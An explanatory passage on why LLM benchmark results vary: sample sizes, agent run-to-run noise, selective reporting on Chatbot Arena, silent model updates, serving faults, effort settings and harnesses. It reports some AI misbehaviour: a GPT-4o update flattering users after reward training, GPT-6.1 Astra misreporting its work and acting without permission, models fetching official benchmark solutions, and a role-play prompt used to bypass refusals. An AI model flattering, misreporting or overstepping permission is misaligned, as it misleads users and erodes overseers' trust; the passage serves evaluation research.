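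Miller also calculates how many questions a paired comparison needs to detect a three-point gain. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes between the two models' results, his formula gives about 730, not the 969 he reports. The figure of 969 would be right for a correlation of one third. The figure of 730 applies only if the evaluator knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model answers every question only once, the comparison needs about 3,600 questions.

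Asking each question several times helps a good deal on a short test. Under the same assumptions, and with the slip corrected, a test of 198 questions (the length of GPQA-Diamond) can reliably detect a gain of about 13 points if each model answers each question once, and about seven points if each model answers it ten times.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to save the computation of repeated answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one true-or-false question and 40% of the time on another. At a temperature of 0, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The score no longer varies between runs, but two questions of nearly equal difficulty for the model now count as a complete success and a complete failure. In Miller's own example, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is then the same as for a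 single answer per question at the normal temperature, and repetition can no longer reduce it.

### Agents vary more

Small differences can grow more when a model works as an agent, because one early choice can affect every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used three models with two harnesses each, and ran every combination ten times at each of two temperatures. The score for the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at a temperature of 0, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points.

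If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1, so only a gap of more than four points would be significant. Published improvements are often smaller. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that gains of two to three points are common in comparisons between systems and fall within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. It also cautions that this variation may differ in size for other tasks and models, so evaluators should measure their own.

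*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each system, and a one-point gain about 36. By the same arithmetic as before, the standard error of the difference with k runs of each system is 1.5 × √(2/k), and 2.8 times that equals two points when k is about nine. However, these runs all use the same 500 tasks, so they can show only that one system is better on those tasks. How reliably that result extends to new tasks depends on the number of tasks tested.

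Some agent tests vary less. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one set-up of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times and got an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94, though five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. The average was stable even though results on half of the 32 individual test points changed between runs. The agent passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time.

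For someone who wants to use an agent, this inconsistency may matter more than the average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task, but Qwen's scores varied so widely over three runs that its best score was not a reliable guide to its performance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two further measures: how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, and how often it succeeds every time. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, these rates are 99% and 51%.

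### The best of many variants

All these calculations assume the evaluator decides which results to report before seeing them. Choosing the best result afterwards biases the score upward. If ten runs of the same system differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. With Bjarnason and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.5 points, luck alone adds 2.3 points, as much as many published improvements. The best of 27 would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

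Developers have been able to select in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the result they chose. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had submitted four private variants for the study.

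Two of Cohere's submissions were identical copies of one model, yet they received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each rating was about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. A developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving the model. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

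The gain from 27 variants is much less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much spread Singh and colleagues assumed between variants. Its own simulation of identical submissions found negligible differences after 50 variants, an effect at least ten times smaller than they claimed.

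The margins in Cohere's experiment allow a rough independent estimate of how much chance can raise the top rating. If they are 95% ranges, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error. A gain of 50 or 100 points is therefore plausible only if the variants really differ in quality. In that case, choosing the best one is partly a legitimate way to find a better model, or at least one that Arena's users prefer.

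LMArena defended its policy in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in after a model is chosen. According to The Decoder, LMArena also said that it ranks only the model the developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, replied that this misses the issue, because a company can still use the scores to pick which model to release and keep the other scores hidden.

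New votes reduce the advantage a model gained from luck, because they played no part in its selection. They do so more slowly if the old votes still count. If the platform weights all votes equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve the advantage, and reducing it to a tenth would take 18,000 new votes. LMArena promised to mark a rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

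Singh and colleagues want the platform to publish every score and to limit how many private variants each company can test, for example to three at a time. A developer can also avoid the problem by using one set of questions or votes to choose a variant and reporting its score on another set. The reported score may be lower, but it will not be inflated by the selection.

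## Updates to a model that keeps its name

When a developer updates a model without renaming it, tests from before and after the update measure two different models. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by only slightly more than chance could easily explain. Several other changes were very large, but researchers disagreed about what they meant.

### Eight tasks in March and June 2023

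Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of their study, from July 2023, covered four tasks, and a revised version covered eight. GPT-4's results changed most on these six:

| Task and measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
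| Programming problems: code accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. It improved on both number tasks, answered slightly more of the sensitive questions and did worse on the Wikipedia questions. Both models gained about two points on a set of visual puzzles.

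OpenAI probably intended some of these changes. A model is not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so answering fewer of them meant it was safer. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When Chen and colleagues put the same questions in a story that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both months.

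GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of the opinion survey's 1,506 questions in both months, but 27% of its answers changed between the two snapshots, far more than the 2.8% and 7.0% that changed when Chen and colleagues ran one snapshot twice. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that every study of drift needs such a comparison of a model with itself, and describes these two figures as the closest published precedent.

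Two test dates cannot show whether a model changed gradually or all at once. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month and found that scores changed mostly in steps, between March and April and again between June and July, which suggests that new versions were released at those times. On a reading test, for example, the score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. One exception was ChatGPT's score for identifying emotions in text, which rose by four points in July and had lost nearly all of that gain by September.

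### Prime numbers

The most famous result came from the first version of the study. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no".

The revised version added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the mixed set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The June snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper's text gives 99.7%, but the two shares that it adds up come to 98.7%.)

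Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), a response to the first version, had already reported a test on composite numbers. They generated 500 products of two primes in the same range and removed any with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 did the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

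The revised data do not necessarily contradict this, although GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March. If its answers on the primes were the same as in the first version, it also recognised 352 of the 500 composite numbers, or 70%. However, 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84% on the revised test.

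The match does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it means the score is not evidence of a better method. GPT-4's written steps do not settle the question either. For 19,997, it listed the primes it had to try as divisors, then wrote that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues present this answer as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor present it as a pretence of reasoning. In another answer, GPT-4 divided 4,323 by 3, got 1,441 and added "with a remainder", although the division is exact.

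### The missing working

The June snapshot of GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its working. Although the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, the model's answers on the prime-number task shrank from an average of 638 characters to four, enough for only "yes" or "no". Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change when they repeated the test.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this mattered by running both number tasks with and without the instruction to think step by step. The second task was to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

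| Snapshot | Primes, direct | Primes, step by step | Happy numbers, direct | Happy numbers, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

The happy-number test is better evidence than the prime test because no simple guess produces a high score. In March, GPT-4 scored 83.6%, so it must have done most of the arithmetic. In June, it nearly always answered 0 or 1 and was right about a third of the time. When asked for a direct answer, it did no worse in June than in March, so the drop came from leaving out the intermediate steps. A language model can use what it has already written when it produces the next word, and a ten-character reply is too short for a long calculation.

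GPT-3.5's gain on the prime-number questions was also related to whether it reasoned before answering. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. Sometimes the reasoning reached the right conclusion, but only the initial "No" counted toward the score. In June it usually reasoned first.

### Formatting mistakes

GPT-4 appeared to get much worse at programming because it added a few characters around its code. Chen and colleagues sent its solutions to 50 easy problems straight to LeetCode, a website that runs and tests submitted code. Although the prompt asked for only the code, in June GPT-4 put three quotation marks before and after it, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly, and LeetCode rejected the code.

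| Snapshot | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

Removing the extra text turns a fall of 42 points into a gain of 18. With only 50 problems, that gain is 1.9 standard errors without pairing the results by problem, so it is not clear that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but the data give no sign that it had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the first version for not checking whether the code was correct. That was not quite accurate, since LeetCode does run tests, but they were right that GPT-4 lost points for its formatting.

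On the Wikipedia questions, formatting had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues used LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which requires replies in a fixed format. In one example from March, GPT-4 correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but LangChain could not read the reply and returned an error. The jump from 1.2% to 37.8% may come more from formatting than from better research.

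Chen and colleagues suggest that many of GPT-4's changes occurred because it became worse at following instructions. In the test with the largest drop, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. But in June GPT-4 still put its answer in brackets, and failed because it capitalized the word. On three other formatting instructions, its results moved by four points or less. They fell more when two instructions were combined, by 24 points for removing quotation marks while adding a comma to each word. The evidence supports a change in specific behaviors, some of them inconvenient, better than a general decline.

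### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt), which many readers had mistaken for capability (what it can do). They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, and that later fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. Since developers repeat only the fine-tuning, a model's behaviour should vary far more between updates than its capabilities. They found nothing in the study that contradicted this.

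This is convincing for three of the results. GPT-4 could still write the code. It declined most of the survey questions on the stated ground that they were subjective, which has nothing to do with ability. It may never have had the ability it seemed to lose on the prime-number questions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports Kapoor's guess that the fine-tuning data after March contained fewer primes and more composite numbers, which changed the default answer from "yes" to "no".

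The happy numbers are a harder case, and they were not in the version that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got about 84% right in March and about a third right in June. To test whether the capability was gone, someone would have to get the June snapshot to write out the steps, for instance by putting a worked example in the prompt or by asking for each number's chain of sums before the total. If its score then returned to the March level, only its behaviour had changed. If it wrote out the steps and got many more of them wrong than the March snapshot did, it had lost some of its ability to do the arithmetic. Neither team reports such a test.

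A single prompt that reliably works proves that a model has a capability, but failed prompts cannot prove that the capability is gone, because another prompt might work. Strictly speaking, the claim that an update left capabilities intact therefore cannot be refuted. Researchers can test it if they limit the effort spent eliciting the capability. For example, they could try the same 20 prompts on both snapshots and compare the best scores on new questions. With access to the weights, they could also train the newer snapshot briefly on a few examples. If that restored the old score, most of what the task requires was probably still there.

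Settings can hide a change as well as create one. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on medical advice, some of it deliberately and subtly harmful, then tested whether the model had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured the model's tendencies, not its skills, and he caused the change himself in a small model. But the experiment shows why a test under one setting cannot establish that an update changed nothing.

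### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training is a direct test of whether post-training changes capability. Across the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The results on single exams varied much more:

| Exam | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
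| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

These results are weak evidence that post-training improved GPT-4's chemistry at the expense of its economics. The 13-point fall in microeconomics is a difference of four questions, and the 12-point rise on the AMC 12 is a difference of three. In an unpaired comparison, none of the four changes above ten points exceeds 1.6 standard errors. The three-point drop on the long medical test is slightly stronger evidence of a real change, at about 1.7 standard errors, but it is not significant either.

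The average is much more reliable. Its standard error, estimated from the spread of the 28 differences, is about 1.3 points, so an average loss of more than about two points is unlikely. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that post-training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. But OpenAI included worked examples in the prompts, which helps a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The test also doesn't cover the update between March and June, or whether a model will still write out a long calculation when asked.

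### The cost to users

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it makes little difference to someone whose software has stopped working whether the model cannot do the task or merely does not. People work hard to find prompts that suit their purpose, and an update can make those prompts useless. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built data tools on GPT, told Scientific American that users come to trust a certain behaviour and it then changes without their knowledge.

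Judging by the programming test, a company that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%. One extra line in its software to strip out the quotation marks would have raised the rate to 70%, but somebody would first have had to notice the problem and find its cause. The 10% score would have been an accurate measure of the company's deployed system, though a poor measure of the model.

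In July 2023, OpenAI wrote of its updates that most of its measurements had improved but that performance might get worse on some tasks, according to Scientific American. James Zou, one of the study's three authors, compared fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. He also said it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

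### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. The company reported that the one it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

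OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to post-training. In one stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

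The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include mathematics and programming, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because, like the new reward signal, it relied largely on whether people liked the answers.

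By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem with its new version of GPT-4o. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Depending on the day, anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT that week could therefore have tested the old model, the new model, or the new model with a different system prompt, and all three might have scored about the same on an exam.

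In June, OpenAI withdrew another update, a snapshot of o4-mini meant to improve the length of the model's answers, within a week of releasing it. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content.

### GPT-5 and later updates

Outside researchers found a much larger change in GPT-5. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusion or mania or are drawn to conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A fixed snapshot of GPT-5 then marked the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

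The test used an alias that, according to OpenAI, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using. In August 2025, the model behind the alias showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, it showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour. The equivalent alias for GPT-4o gave about the same results on both dates, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the shift.

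The release notes suggest a cause that Kirgis and colleagues do not mention. On 3 October, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-5 Instant, the version that answers without long reasoning, to make it better at recognising distress, calming conversations and directing people to help. The same behaviour increased in the tests, but the published dates are not exact enough to show that the October test came after the update.

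The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour, well short of tenfold. They did not score the August conversations. A result for an alias still needs a date, and it may not apply to later versions. But GPT-4o's results held steady over the same two months, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is practically pointless if a company can change the model the next day.

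OpenAI has continued to update models without renaming them. In 2026 it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The release notes describe the changes in general terms, such as a more measured tone or fewer teasing phrases at the end of an answer, and give no test scores that would show whether anything else changed.

OpenAI documented a later update more fully. On 7 October 2026, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a safety report on an update to two models that kept their names. The report has separate sections on subjects including hallucinations, health, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. Outsiders can compare results like these with those for earlier versions if OpenAI keeps the tests the same.

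Testing can also stop an update before anyone uses it. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release that October. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to laziness, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission. Unlike the GPT-4o update, it would have had a new name, but it similarly improved on one kind of behaviour and got worse on others. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when other results looked good.

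## Changes in serving software, settings and instructions

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model itself. A deployed system can also start answering differently with the same weights if the provider changes the software that runs the model, a default setting or the standing instructions. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it.

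### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor. It sells access through the cloud services of Amazon and Google and through its own API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the model. In early August 2025 some users began to report worse answers, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the three separate faults the company found.

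The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. The share never rose above 0.18% for requests made through Amazon's service, and it stayed below 0.0004% for those made through Google's.

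The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to words that should have been very unlikely. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine.

The third fault was in how the software chose each word. Before drawing a word, the software narrows the choice to the most likely candidates, and Anthropic used an approximate method to find them faster. In late August, Anthropic removed an old workaround that it thought it no longer needed. This exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor, and under some conditions the most likely word dropped off the list. For example, if the candidates were "Paris" at 90%, "Lyon" at 6% and "Nice" at 4%, and "Paris" was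 dropped, the software would choose "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40% of the time.

The same prompt could trigger this fault on one request and not on the next, depending on what else the processor was doing. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the pattern. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

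Anthropic normally runs benchmarks before making a change and tries the change on small groups first. It gave several reasons why these checks had not worked. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong word may not change the final answer. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company had relied too much on noisy evaluations and did not run them continuously on the servers that customers used.

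A benchmark could hardly have detected the first fault. On a 200-question test, the initial rate of 0.8% would have affected fewer than two questions on average, and the worst hour's rate of 16% about 32. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misdirected answers were. If accuracy on them fell by ten percentage points, the score in the worst hour would have dropped by 1.6 points, about half the standard error of a test that size. Regular users were much more likely to encounter the fault. At the initial rate, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one going to the wrong server, if each request had been routed independently.

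### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved the weights:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
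| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later said this was the wrong tradeoff.

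The second change was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made a particular edit. To make sessions resume faster, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn until the session ended. Claude worked with less and less of that record, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

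The third change was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one bad result among several evaluations could be chance. Finding it in two models makes that less likely.

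None of the three changes affected the API, so a benchmark run through it with its own effort setting would not have detected the problems that Claude Code users rightly complained about. Even a benchmark run inside Claude Code could have missed the deleted reasoning, because automated tests seldom leave a session idle for an hour, whereas people often do. Willison (2026) had 11 sessions open that had been idle that long, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in recently started ones.

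The date of a test would have mattered as much as the route. Someone using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with its default settings could have run into the first two problems on 1 April, none on 12 April and the third on 18 April.

### Reasoning effort as a curve

Anthropic could lower the effort level without changing the model's weights because the level is part of the model's input. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the software sends the level with the prompt, and that the model has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. In the guide's example, the higher of two levels produced about seven times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) as the lower one.

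One set of weights therefore has many scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for OpenAI's model at its five levels, on the version of the Intelligence Index introduced in October 2026:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
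| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium added nine points and used 7.9 million more tokens, or less than a million per point. Raising it from extra high to maximum added two points and used 22 million more tokens, or 11 million per point. The average cost per task was $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at maximum, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 52 at its default setting, so users who don't change the setting won't get the performance behind the reported score of 57.

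More thinking time often brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, plots each reasoning model's results at different thinking levels as a line. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. On an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, which took 11 times as many tokens. Gaining the last point raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. About 4% of the output came from other models, because when Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its software passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

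The ranking of two models may depend on the effort setting. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Astra 58 to 57 at maximum effort but lost 35 to 43 at low effort. Comparing models at levels with the same name may not be fair, since each company defines its own levels. In the Fable 5.1 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer tokens at medium effort than Fable did at low. A score is easier to interpret when it is reported with both its cost and its effort setting.

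### One model in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can matter. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. For ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation ran the same model in two harnesses at six effort levels. The table gives the scores and the total cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars:

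| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

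The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and, when a game gets long, replaces the older history with a summary. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

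With the standard harness, scores also did not rise steadily with effort, and the no-effort run scored almost 18 points higher than the low-effort run. The no-effort run was also the most expensive with that harness, perhaps because a model that has not understood a game makes more moves and each move needs another request.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. Puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used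 a sixth of the output tokens.

Many reports then compared results from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a gain of about 55 points over Sol, but the mixed comparison showed a gain of about 92.

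Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its provider's own tools, which any developer can use. It now publishes both results. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use its own products' settings. That is good advice for a customer, but we can't tell from such tests how much of a lead is due to the model itself.

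Swapping harnesses often matters far less than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three programming harnesses on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure ordinary run-to-run variation. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

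The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored eight to nine points below the other two, and the lower scores coincided with answers that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. A harness comparison on one model therefore may not hold for another.

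A harness may matter most when it withholds something the task requires, which would reconcile these results. All three programming harnesses let a model see what it has already done, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness removes most of the model's reasoning. Liu and Han also cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% when connected to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when fully connected. Internet access, by contrast, can inflate scores. In Liu and Han's first runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the official solution in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection.

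Gaps between harnesses can exceed the gains that developers report for new models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while papers often present improvements of two to four points as meaningful progress. But many such gaps come from tests with very few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed ten of 15 customer-service tasks in its best harness and six in its worst. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its total rose from 11 to 13, so a difference of four tasks is weak evidence that one harness is better than another.

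Medical tasks show the same dependence on the model. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. They divided the variation in scores into four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction measures whether a harness suits some models better than others. Suppose model A scores 60 in one harness and 50 in another, while model B scores 40 and 50. Both harnesses average 50 across the two models, but model A leads by 20 points in the first and ties with model B in the second. Model A averages ten points more than model B, and the interaction accounts for half of the variation in scores.

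In the real data, the harness effect and the interaction together made up about a quarter of the variation. That share would be smaller if the five models had differed more in ability, so it can't be assumed for other sets of models. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B, one of the five, scored 49% in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered.

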